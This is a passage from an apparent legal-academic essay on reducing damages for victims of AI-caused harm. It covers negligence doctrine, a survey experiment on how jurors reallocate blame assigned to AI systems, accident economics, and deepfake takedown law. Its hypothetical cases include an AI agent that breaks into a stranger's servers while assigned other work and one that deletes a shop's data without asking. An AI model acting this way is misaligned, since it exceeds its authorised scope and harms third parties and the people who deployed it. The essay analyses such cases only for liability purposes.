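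Cortina and colleagues remark that nobody thinks people killed in car accidents invited their deaths by driving on the freeway. Courts likewise don't reduce damages because the victim was on the road, though they sometimes reduce them because the victim wasn't wearing a seat belt or wasn't looking. Using the road is an ordinary freedom, and asking people to take care while they use it is a separate and modest demand.

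Her carelessness must also have contributed to her injury. If the car's sensors would have missed her on a marked crossing too, then crossing elsewhere did not cause her injury. If she did step out without looking, some reduction in damages is fair, though a small one for the reasons Schwartz and Simons give. Simons would be less forgiving if she was dodging cars for fun. The reduction probably won't make anyone safer because, as Simons says, the prospect of smaller damages is unlikely to stop someone who knowingly risks serious injury by walking into traffic.

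In the hardest case, a software firm knows about a flaw in its servers. The supplier issued a free patch three months earlier, but when one of the firm's engineers asked for time to install it, a manager refused. Another company's AI agent, which was supposed to be doing something else, finds the flaw and breaks in. The firm sues the company that deployed the agent.

The firm resembles the woman with the Instagram account in one respect, because its flaw was dangerous only if someone else misbehaved. Under *LeRoy*, the flax-straw case, the firm could assume that its neighbours will obey the law. The deployer also has little ground to complain about the flaw, since flaws in other people's systems are the reason for keeping an agent under control.

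But the firm was not just exercising a freedom, because it had a specific warning and failed to make a cheap repair, which exposed its customers as well as itself. Simons distinguishes "pure" carelessness, which endangers only the victim, from "impure" carelessness, which also endangers others and so better justifies reducing the victim's damages. Schwartz disagrees. He thinks injured customers can sue the firm, and that letting the deployer use the same failure to reduce the damages it owes counts that failure twice.

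An example from Simons seems to answer this. A precaution costs $50 and would prevent $40 of expected harm to the person who takes it and $40 to other people. The $80 total justifies the precaution, but neither figure does alone, so anyone who leaves out the risk to others will conclude that skipping the precaution was reasonable. The firm's customers would claim for their own losses, and the discount applies only to the firm's, so the firm doesn't pay for the same loss twice.

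So the firm should lose part of its damages, and the analogy with victim precipitation largely fails. The reduction should not be very large, since the deployer sent out an agent that broke into a stranger's computers. The firm could lose more for what it did afterwards. If it discovered the break-in on Monday and left the agent's access open until Friday, many courts would not make the deployer pay for any of the avoidable damage in between. Simons describes this as the usual treatment of victims who unreasonably let their losses grow, although courts are lenient about what counts as unreasonable.

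### When the victim's conduct should count

The three cases suggest that a court can defensibly count a victim's conduct if all of these conditions hold:

1. The conduct was careless before anything went wrong, by a standard that applies equally to people who behaved in the same way and came to no harm.
2. Reasonable care would have prevented the loss, or at least the part of it that the court deducts. Reputation and personality don't count.
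3. Taking care would not have meant giving up an ordinary freedom, such as appearing in public or walking home at night.
4. The defendant did not intend the harm. If the defendant's failing was to let a deliberate wrongdoer through, the victim's carelessness counts only if the victim also owed other people a duty to keep that wrongdoer out.
5. The court has seen the defendant's records as well as the victim's, and does not rely only on the account of whoever gains from the reduction.
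6. Risks to oneself weigh less than risks to others, and the reduction applies to compensation only, never to a fine or a prison sentence.

The third and fourth conditions each protect the woman with the Instagram account. The pedestrian and the firm can each lose some compensation if the evidence of their fault is strong enough.

Many people would reject this list. The English scholar Patrick Atiyah, whom Schwartz cites, wanted to abolish the defence in all negligence claims for personal injury, so the pedestrian would be compensated in full. Robert Stevens, whom Simons quotes, holds that the risks a person runs with his own interests "are nobody's concern but mine". Simons could not accept the first condition as it stands, because he thinks some victims should bear the cost of choices that were not careless. An official Australian review of negligence law in 2002 opposed holding motorists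 to a higher standard of attention than pedestrians, and would presumably object to giving less weight to risks people take only with their own safety. Harel would also allow a shorter prison sentence.

A strict follower of Coase would see no reason to protect an ordinary freedom that someone could give up with little loss. AI companies and their insurers would probably fight hardest over the fourth condition, because it removes their best argument against individual victims in cases where the user cannot be found and only the company is left to pay.

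## Do people shift blame for AI harm onto the victim?

Jurors who set a victim's percentage of fault may not think in terms of conditions like these. Some also blame the AI system itself, which no court can order to pay. If a juror gives the system 15% of the fault and then learns that it cannot be at fault, the juror has to reassign that 15%. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when that share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

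### Taking the machine out of the verdict

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented cases, for 398 sets of answers. In every case, somebody other than the victim gives the AI system its instructions. Two of the cases are the fake kidnapping and the deleted shop data. In another, a novelist emails his unpublished book to friends as an ordinary PDF, although his publisher had advised him to consider view-only links. One friend, an editor, uploads it to an AI system and asks for feedback to pass on. The AI company trains its system on uploads by default, strangers extract long passages and post them online, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 deal.

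In the last case, a man with obesity asks a fit friend for a weight-loss plan. The friend gets a diet from an AI system and adds his own suggestion of a weekly 24-hour fast. The diet comes with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The man knows he has a kidney condition, but he tells nobody and ignores the warning. The fasting, not the diet, puts him in hospital, and he is left with a $100,000 bill. He barely counts as a non-user, since he read the system's advice and chose how much of it to follow.

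The participants went through their two cases three times. First they divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Then they learned that the system was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the final round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the system much more often in the manuscript case (40% of answers) and the deleted-data case (37%), where the company had helped to cause the harm, than in the kidnapping (16%) and diet (10%) cases, where it had not. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault because it deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

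Blaming the AI system in the story was only weakly related to seeing AI systems as similar to people. Those who thought that the AI systems they used themselves could plan, control themselves or feel pain were hardly more likely to blame it. Both correlations were about 0.1.

### Where the 15% went

In the manuscript case, three participants first divided the blame identically: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer assign a share to the AI system, their answers diverged. The dollar amounts below assume comparative negligence and several liability.

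| Participant | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | Author collects if both can pay | Author collects if only the company can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

In P167, the system's whole share of the blame moved to the company, so none shifted to anyone else. In P033, some blame did shift to other people. The author's share rose by 15 points and the editor's by 10, while the company's share fell.

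P099 is harder to classify. Nguyen and colleagues' *absolute* reference assumes that the company takes on all of the system's fault, as it did in P167's answer. By that measure, P099 leaked 8 points, 2 to the author and 6 to the editor. But P099 had only kept the three remaining parties' shares in the same ratio as before. Their first shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2, which round to P099's answer. Against this *proportional* reference, P099 leaked nothing, while P033 still leaked 17 points, 13 of them to the author.

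The choice of reference changes the headline figure a great deal. Participants gave the AI system some fault in 97 of the sets of answers that passed the check. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the victim only in 23, to the user only in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%): to the victim only in 10, to the user only in 13, and to both in 3. (Two participants had put all the fault on the system, which left no ratio to preserve.)

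The gap between 73% and 27% is mostly a disagreement about law, so better data on jurors would not close it. If an AI system is like an employee or a product, its fault is the company's fault, and a juror who assigns any of it elsewhere treats someone unfairly. If it is more like a bankrupt co-defendant, a juror who divides its share proportionally is doing what American courts commonly do when they reallocate a missing share. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to the first view.

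Each measure also has a flaw. Under the absolute measure, the company should absorb the system's fault even in the kidnapping and diet cases, where it had not caused the loss. The published percentages imply that 25 of the 97 answers came from those two cases. Even if blame leaked in all 25, it also leaked in 46 of the other 72 (64%), so excluding the two cases would lower the figure but not remove the effect.

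The proportional measure can miss leakage that hurts victims badly. Suppose a juror in the deleted-data case gives 65% of the blame to the AI system, 20% to the shop, 15% to the restaurant owner and none to the company. Redistributing the AI system's share in the same ratio puts 57% on the shop and 43% on the restaurant owner. The measure would show no leakage, even though the shop's share has nearly tripled and the company still gets none of the blame.

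Both counts include small shifts, so they measure how often blame moved but not how far. Nguyen and colleagues counted any change larger than one point or a tenth of the system's original share, whichever was greater.

Of the 389 sets of answers that passed the check, 40 (10%) showed some blame leaking to victims by the absolute measure and 13 (3%) by the proportional one. The fault that participants assigned to victims directly probably matters more. With the AI system excluded, they put an average of 41% of the fault on the shop owner and 64% on the man with the kidney condition.

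On average, people assigned the kidnapped couple roughly the 20% of the fault that the researchers had been aiming for, but few chose a number near it. In the group for which Nguyen and colleagues report the spread of answers, 37 of 44 gave the couple either no fault or more than 20%. An influencer with a valid claim might therefore receive full damages from one jury and much less from another.

### Reasons for caution

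The most serious weakness is that no participants repeated the first task unchanged. People who answer the same question twice often change their minds a little, so some of the shift might have happened even if the AI system had stayed on the list. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants their earlier answers, which rules out simple forgetting, but participants may still have reconsidered.

The experiment also had no comparison case in which a human caused the harm, so it can't show that people treat victims worse because a machine was involved. If a technician had deleted the shop's files and the court had then removed him from the verdict form, his share of the blame might have shifted to the shop in the same way.

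The researchers also wrote the victims to be partly at fault, aiming for a share of 10% to 50% depending on the case. In the comprehension check, the correct answer was that the husband could have called his wife. The practice questions were all about whether the pensioner who lost his benefits was to blame. The study is therefore a poor test of how readily people blame victims without prompting, but still a reasonable test of where the AI system's share of the blame goes.

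The sample was small and unusual. Every participant had a university degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit before finishing. With 190 participants, the true share who blame AI systems could plausibly be from 30% to 43%. Participants judged each case alone from a single paragraph, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and debates the case before reaching a verdict. Discussion might expose a careless reallocation of blame, or one confident juror might persuade the others to accept it.

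### The nearest human

Users received leaked blame somewhat more often than victims did, in 48 sets of answers compared with 40. This fits Elish's (2019) argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over what an automated system did. The paper examined well-known accidents involving such systems and the press coverage of them. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

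The influencer's husband was close to the harm but did not operate the system, so blame leakage extends Elish's idea to people who had no control over the system.

Experiments on automated cars give the idea some support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about invented cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that leaving safety standards to juries could mean failing to regulate these cars properly.

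In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, researcher Iyad Rahwan predicted that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmakers. Evidence since then is mixed. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver but did not absolve the company. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

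People can blame an AI system without excusing its developer. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) analysed blame for the AI system, its developer and its user separately. People who cited the machine's role when explaining their answers blamed the developer slightly more than others did, and the user no more or less. Those who thought it absurd to blame software tended to blame the developer less.

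This suggests that the leakage of blame from the company to the system comes partly from the verdict form. Jurors whose percentages must add up to 100 may blame the company less because they have assigned some blame to the system, whereas jurors who can rate each party separately don't have to choose between them. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment avoided the problem by reasoning that a machine's "creator should bear the burden" if the machine can't. A judge could tell jurors to reason the same way, at least where the law makes the company responsible for its system, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

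### Suspicion of people who sue

Jurors were finding fault with victims long before cases involved AI. The American psychologist Valerie Hans interviewed 269 jurors from 36 civil cases involving businesses. *Whiplash*, by Hans and Dee (2003), reports that these jurors looked for ways the injured people had contributed to their own injuries, and that many were hostile even to plaintiffs they eventually decided in favour of. An earlier paper from the same research, *Jurors' Judgments of Business Liability in Tort Cases* (1992), reports that their accounts of the case focused more on what the plaintiff had done than on what the business should have done.

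Interviews can't show that the suspicion was unfair, because some of those plaintiffs may have been careless or dishonest. Experiments by Neal Feigenson and his colleagues, which Hans and Dee summarise, are better evidence because the researchers could make the victim blameless. Participants held a worker 22% responsible for his accident even though he had obeyed every rule. They gave a homeowner 14% of the blame for injuries from a faulty valve on the gas company's propane tank.

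This is stronger evidence that people assign victims fault they don't deserve than anything in Nguyen and colleagues' results. If the worker lost $100,000, his share of the fault would cost him $22,000 under comparative negligence and the entire claim under contributory negligence.

Hans and Dee attribute the habit of blaming victims partly to the need to believe in a just world and partly to politics. In one national survey, 92% of Americans agreed that there were far too many frivolous lawsuits, and jurors who believed this were more likely to doubt the plaintiff. People were also more likely to believe in a broken bone than in a whiplash injury that a doctor had confirmed, perhaps because whiplash doesn't show on an X-ray. Respondents who had suffered whiplash, or knew someone close who had, were more sympathetic. The distress caused by a cloned voice or a fake nude is also invisible,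 so its victims may well meet the same doubts from jurors who have never experienced anything similar.

However, jurors can also be hard on companies. *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1997) describes two experiments in which people on jury duty judged a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. In the first experiment, they were more likely to find the corporation liable and awarded more against it. Hans likewise found that jurors expected better conduct from corporations than from individuals. An AI company therefore can't rely on jurors' suspicion of the victim, which may hurt victims most when they sue another private person, such as the fan who made the recordings.

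### When jurors know what their numbers cost

In their final round, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would blame victims less readily if they saw the effect on compensation. Two-thirds of the participants learned about a rule under which a small change in assigned fault can sharply change the payout, such as the 50% bar on recovery or joint and several liability, and a calculator showed them the compensation their percentages would produce. The others learned only about rules without such a jump.

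Participants rarely moved across a cliff. Those who knew about it did so in 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not. Nine of those 10 moves helped the victim. Across all four rules combined, knowing about a cliff raised the share of answers on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6, but no single rule had a clear effect.

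The participants who crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One cut the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to escape the bar, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had led the editor to think his upload was safe, though the case didn't say so.

Real verdicts show a much larger difference. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 American jury verdicts from 2001 and 2005:

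| Victim's share of fault | States with the pure rule | States with a 51% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Some of the victims missing from the bottom row may not have sued. Best and Donohue reply that this can't explain the surplus in the row just above, because victims can't predict a jury's percentages precisely enough to sue when they would be assigned 49% of the blame but not when they would be assigned 51%.

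Their reply is only partly convincing. When cases disappear from one row, the percentages in the others rise. If juries everywhere behaved alike and the missing cases had simply never reached trial, the three upper rows in the bar states would be about 59%, 14% and 19%. That alone would explain more than half of the surplus at exactly 50%. But the 40–49% row is still well above its expected level and the top row is below its own, as one would expect if some juries were reducing the victim's share of fault just enough to allow recovery.

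Better evidence comes from an experiment in which mock juries deliberated. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, had 489 students watch a four-hour simulated trial about a young woman who was badly injured when she pulled out in front of a pizza company's truck. Some juries knew that she would get nothing if she was more than 50% at fault. They put an average of 44% of the fault on the defendants, compared with 34% in juries that did not know. But they also tended to award less when she won, so her average recovery, counting the juries that awarded her nothing, was about the same in both groups.

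Real jurors would probably respond more to a bar on compensation than Nguyen and colleagues' participants did. In Leibman and colleagues' study, the jurors had not already chosen percentages when the plaintiff's lawyer told them about the bar in his closing speech, and over a third of those who knew about it admitted that it had influenced them. Nguyen and colleagues' participants had already committed themselves to numbers twice and had those numbers in front of them. Many of their answers were also far from the threshold at which the victim would lose compensation. In the cases testing contributory negligence, only 23% of answers gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers thought a merciful juror might drop to zero.

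Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They argue that jurors would not invent fault in innocent companies to ensure the victim gets paid. They estimate that the rule increases such fault by 0.6 points, but their data are compatible with an increase as large as 7.5. They also concede that the rule does not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 sets of answers.

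### Blaming the woman in the picture

For sexual deepfakes, the closest older evidence comes from research on real intimate images shared without consent. According to *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a review of that research, people assign more blame to victims who made the image themselves. One group of students felt that anyone who takes such a picture should have known it might spread. A deepfake victim has made no such picture, so people will probably blame her less, though she may have posted the ordinary photo that the faker used.

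People sometimes place part of the blame on the victim. PsyPost (2022) describes research by Fido and colleagues in which people who believed more strongly in a just world were more likely to blame the victim of a pornographic deepfake. They were also more likely to share the deepfake.

Eaton and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw a computer-generated nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, presented as a deepfake. Participants rated how much the victim and the perpetrator were to blame for creating the image and for sharing it, and how much each act had harmed the victim. Male participants held the perpetrator less responsible than female participants did and thought the victim was harmed less. Overall, participants thought female victims suffered more harm than male victims,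 as participants in Fido's research had.

Ratings like these can't be converted into percentages of fault, but they suggest another way a victim could receive less money, because a jury decides the size of the loss as well as who caused it. A man whose colleagues shared a fake nude of him could be found 0% at fault and still receive very little if the jurors don't believe it hurt him much.

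## What can non-users be expected to do to protect themselves?

Anyone who blames the influencer's husband for not phoning her assumes a phone call was an easy way to prevent the loss. Economists test such assumptions by comparing the burden of each side's precautions with the harm they would have prevented.

### Adding up the costs

The American economist Steven Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, looks for the outcome with the lowest total of

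*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*L*

Here *x* is what the injurer spends on precautions and *y* is what the victim spends, counting time, trouble and lost income as well as money. *L* is the loss if an accident happens, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as either side spends more. The expected loss is *p*(*x*, *y*) times *L*, so a 15% chance of losing $100,000 counts as $15,000. A precaution is worth taking only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, so the best outcome usually still includes some accidents.

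Shavell's main example, with his figures multiplied by 1,000, fits the deleted-data case. Suppose the AI company can spend $3,000 on a feature that asks before deleting files, and the electronics shop can spend $2,000 on backups.

In an example with invented figures, a voice-cloning company can spend $3,000 checking that its users have permission to copy a voice. An influencer can take her videos down to protect her voice, but that costs her $20,000 in income and barely helps, because other people have already saved copies.

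| Who takes care | Shop: precautions + expected loss | Influencer: precautions + expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 + $15,000 = $15,000 | $0 + $15,000 = $15,000 |
| Victim only | $2,000 + $12,000 = $14,000 | $20,000 + $14,000 = $34,000 |
| Company only | $3,000 + $10,000 = $13,000 | $3,000 + $10,000 = $13,000 |
| Both | $5,000 + $6,000 = $11,000 | $23,000 + $9,000 = $32,000 |

The shop should buy backups even if the company is careful, because spending $2,000 on them would still save $4,000. The influencer should keep posting, because stopping would cost $20,000 and save $1,000.

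### What each rule leads people to do

Shavell assumes that both sides know the rule and try to keep their own costs down, and that courts demand exactly the precautions that produce the lowest total. The shop and the AI company would then behave as follows:

| Rule | Company takes care? | Shop takes care? | Total cost | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | $14,000 | Shop |
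| Strict liability | Yes | No | $13,000 | Company |
| Strict liability with a victim-fault defence | Yes | Yes | $11,000 | Company |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $11,000 | Shop |
| Negligence with a victim-fault defence | Yes | Yes | $11,000 | Shop |

Under strict liability alone, the shop has no reason to pay for backups, since the company will cover any loss. Adding the defence gives the shop a reason. Under negligence, the defence adds no further incentive. A careful company owes the shop nothing, so the shop expects to bear its own losses and buys backups anyway. Comparative negligence produces the same result. Shavell allows that the defence could be useful if some injurers are careless regardless of the rule, because victims might then count on being able to claim.

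Even under strict liability, the shop would probably have more reason to keep backups than the table suggests. Schwartz estimates that a victim can expect a claim to cover only about $32 of every $100 at risk. At that rate, the shop would bear 68% of the $4,000 that backups save, or $2,720, which is more than the backups cost.

As long as courts don't expect the influencer to take her videos down, strict liability and negligence both lead the company to take care and leave her free to post, with or without the defence. The rules differ only in who bears the remaining $10,000 of expected loss, which is the company under strict liability and her family under negligence.

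Demanding too much of victims can make companies less careful without making victims more careful. Suppose a court wrongly decides that a sensible person would have kept her videos private, and that her failure to do so bars the claim completely. She still won't take them down, because that would cost $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $15,000. But the company now has no reason to check anybody's permission, since it will never have to pay her. The total cost rises from $13,000 to $15,000, and her family bears all of it.

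Comparative negligence does less to weaken a company's incentive to take care. In a negligence claim, a careless company would expect to pay its share of the $15,000, so it would still spend the $3,000 if it expected to be assigned more than 20% of the fault.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) also considers how often people do something risky. A careful driver owes nothing under negligence, so he will drive on a whim even though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Similarly, a company that escapes liability by taking due care can leave strangers' remaining losses out of its prices, so its customers buy too much. An AI company in that position would probably deploy too many agents.

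Strict liability corrects this, but if it comes with a victim-fault defence, victims who take due care have no reason to limit their own activity. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to reduce. With voice cloning, it is clearly better to have fewer clones than fewer people speaking in public.

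### The cheapest cost avoider

According to Shavell, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi was the first to analyse systematically how liability rules affect behaviour. His idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim can prevent it by spending 20, the injurer should take the precaution and the victim should do nothing.

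Looking for a single cheapest avoider is simpler than adding up the costs under every combination of precautions, but Shavell warns that it suits only cases where one side's care is enough to remove the risk. In the deleted-data case, a court that took this approach would miss the best outcome, because the company and the shop should both take precautions.

In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi changed the question slightly, asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the answer. This version takes account of what each party knows. The AI company can test its agent and change it for every customer at once. The shop knows best what its order records are worth, but it knows nothing about the agent.

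Lawmakers followed similar reasoning when they drafted the EU's AI Act. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the drafts tried to give each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. The paper lists duties for providers, importers, distributors and users, but none for the people an AI system might harm.

### Where non-users don't fit the model

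The victims in Shavell's model understand the danger and decide how careful to be. But the influencer may have started posting before voice cloning was cheap, when nobody would have thought of a dance video as a security risk. By the time she hears about voice cloning, she can't get the recordings back.

In his account, the two sides also respond to each other. Pedestrians can see how people drive, and they take more care where drivers are reckless. The electronics shop can't see whether the restaurant's agent asks before deleting files, and may not know that the restaurant uses an agent, so it can't work out how much its own precautions would help.

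The model also pairs one injurer with one victim, whereas a non-user faces every AI tool that could copy their face or voice. If it takes ten minutes to object to one company's use of personal data, objecting to 300 companies takes 50 hours. In one of Shavell's examples, cyclists run into car doors. Most people would say that whoever opens the door should look first, because otherwise cyclists would have to crawl past every parked car in the city. But some precautions work against many threats at once. A backup protects the shop from every agent, and from fires and burglars too.

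The model also assumes, at least in its basic form, that injurers can pay and that money can make up for the loss. But victims can't collect from a scammer who can't be found, and money can't make up for the harm done by a fake nude image.

### The usual advice

In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word that would prove a caller's identity. This is one of the best precautions available because it takes a minute, costs nothing, works against every voice-cloning tool and doesn't require anyone to stay off the internet. Its weakness is that people have to remember the word while they are frightened. Hanging up and calling back is also free. Deborah Del Mastro could have saved $5,400 by calling her daughter, but the scam depended on keeping her too frightened to do so.

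The FBI also suggested limiting the pictures and recordings that people post, and keeping accounts private. In November 2026, *Rising A.I. Scams* (Kiser, 2026) reported a Wisconsin agency's warning that scammers were using AI to make realistic altered images of their targets. Privacy settings may deter less determined scammers, but they don't cover photos that schools, employers and friends put online, and a child can hardly be blamed for a picture that a parent posted. Techdirt recounts that users got Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to produce pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed.

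Opting out of data collection is weaker still for non-users, because someone else often controls the setting. In the mock-jury case about the leaked novel, for example, any choice about training belonged to the editor, not the author. Meta has acknowledged that it may use information about people with no account, such as when they appear in a photo that someone else shares. Opting out after training also does little to remove what a model has already learned.

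Patching software is different because those who can do it are mostly organisations with technical staff. In 2021 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, usually within two weeks if the flaws were new. The software firm that refused a free patch can hardly claim it didn't know about the flaw, but a small shop with no IT staff may not learn of one until attackers break in.

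### Forty-eight hours

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online is too late to prevent it, but in the United States she can now have it removed. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images on request.

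The victim must first ask the platform to remove the image. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, a notice from the adult industry's trade association, her request must include her signature and contact details, identify the image, and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act, encourages platforms to give each request a tracking number.

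If the platform does nothing, the victim has to act again. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs her to a complaints website. The law firm Reed Smith says one complaint is enough to establish a breach if it shows that she sent a valid request and the image is still up. The platform can then face a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, but she gets none of that money, and the Act doesn't give her a right to sue the platform.

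Some evidence suggests that legal duties of this kind change what platforms do. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment that Qiwei Li and colleagues ran on X before the platform rules took effect. They posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people, then reported them while posing as the people shown. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity.

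The experiment covered one platform and did not test the Act. Copyright is a poor remedy for many victims because it normally belongs to whoever took the photo. Still, a gap of 25 to 0 is hard to explain without the legal threat behind a copyright claim.

Enforcement of the Take It Down Act has started. By June 2026, WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) had reported a first conviction, a second criminal case and a warrant to seize two domains. The FTC also warned 12 websites offering "nudify" tools, which alter pictures to make people look naked, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Reporting forms can be hard to find. Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked the big platforms and found a dedicated reporting option on X but none inside TikTok's app, although TikTok did have an online form.

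Sites that exist to share this material are a bigger problem. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that seems to honour no removal requests. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, posts disappear within days, so a request probably arrives too late to matter. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, concludes that action by one platform can work but is not enough unless other platforms act too.

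The Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. The law firm Finnegan points out that the Act protects platforms from liability when they take down a lawful image in good faith. They risk a penalty if they leave an unlawful image up, so their safest course is to remove anything doubtful. Tech Policy Press warns that people may abuse the removal process to censor lawful sexual content.

Li's main criticism is that the law still leaves victims "doing the work". They have to search for the images, document them, report them, check what happened and start again when a copy appears on another site. In Shavell's terms, the victim has to expend *y* on every copy, while the company whose tool made the image could have expended *x* once to block it. The Act is still worth having, since victims are much better off with a right to removal than without one. But it would be perverse if a defendant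 could later argue that a victim should have sent her requests sooner.

### How walking became jaywalking

American pedestrians acquired new duties in a similar way a century ago. In 1910 most people thought city streets were for walking, selling things and playing as well as for vehicles, and that a motorist who drove faster than older kinds of traffic was solely responsible for any harm. *Street Rivals*, by the historian Peter Norton (2007), describes how these views changed. At first, judges mostly defended pedestrians. One ruled in 1913 that Chicago's streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". A safety expert said in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt.

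In 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, Norton estimates that by 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, three-quarters of them on foot. That year, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that would cut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The motor industry paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it. The scare persuaded the industry that it had to change people's minds about who was to blame for the deaths.

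A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Motor clubs and safety campaigners spread the term. Boy Scouts handed cards to offenders, and in New York a clown let a slow Model T bump into him repeatedly while the crowd laughed. In 1925, Los Angeles adopted a strict traffic code that required downtown pedestrians to keep to the crosswalks. Police blew whistles at people who didn't, so that bystanders would make fun of them.

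The carmakers' trade association gave newspapers forms for recording accidents, analysed the completed ones and sent back statistics on who was at fault. Before the first forms came in, its spokesman had already announced that pedestrians caused most of the accidents. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate had noticed a new fashion for attributing 70% to 90% of accidents to jaywalking, and he suspected it was partly a smokescreen.

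Norton (2008), in *Fighting Traffic*, treats this change in ideas as a necessary step before engineers could rebuild cities for cars. The story needs some qualification, because newspapers were using the word "jaywalker" by 1909, and people at first applied it to pedestrians who got in each other's way. An article in *Peter Norton*, Bunk's collection on his work, reports that Kansas City was arresting jaywalkers in 1912. Norton concedes that he can't prove car advertising influenced two newspapers that took the industry's side, and that the Los Angeles one may simply have agreed with its readers. Other historians put more weight on the public's preference for driving, or on city planners who wanted to rebuild for cars.

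The safety advice to pedestrians was also mostly sound. A child who looks both ways is safer, whoever has the better claim to the street, and the Los Angeles campaign led to tunnels for schoolchildren. Under Shavell's model, both drivers and pedestrians probably should have taken care. The problem was that the advice took the place of a limit on cars. A filter that stops an image tool from undressing real people is roughly equivalent to the Cincinnati speed device, and a company that would rather not build such a filter has an interest in telling the public to lock their accounts.

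Pedestrians could protect themselves fairly easily, because they could see the cars and usually had only a short walk to a crosswalk. People who want to show their faces in public have no comparable way to protect themselves from facial recognition.

### When advice becomes a duty

Safety advice can be worth following even when the danger is entirely someone else's fault. Making it a legal duty, however, affects who pays for the harm. Criminologists who studied people's routines distinguished risk from blame, at least in principle, but courts don't always do so.

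The seat-belt case *Froom v Butcher* shows how advice can turn into a duty. The driver who lost 20% of his damages had broken no law, because Britain did not make front-seat belts compulsory until 1983. But the Highway Code already advised people to wear them, and the government had spent heavily on advertisements saying the same. Lord Denning relied on both when he decided that a sensible person would have worn a belt. A court could treat the FBI's advice about a family password the same way, and a victim who had never heard of it might lose part of her damages.

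There is a respectable argument for using official advice to judge whether someone took reasonable care, since it is better evidence than a juror's hunch. Some precautions are also easy to take. Fastening a seat belt, for example, takes two seconds and prevents terrible injuries. If courts ignored every failure to take easy precautions, they would also have to excuse a software firm that refused to install a free patch.

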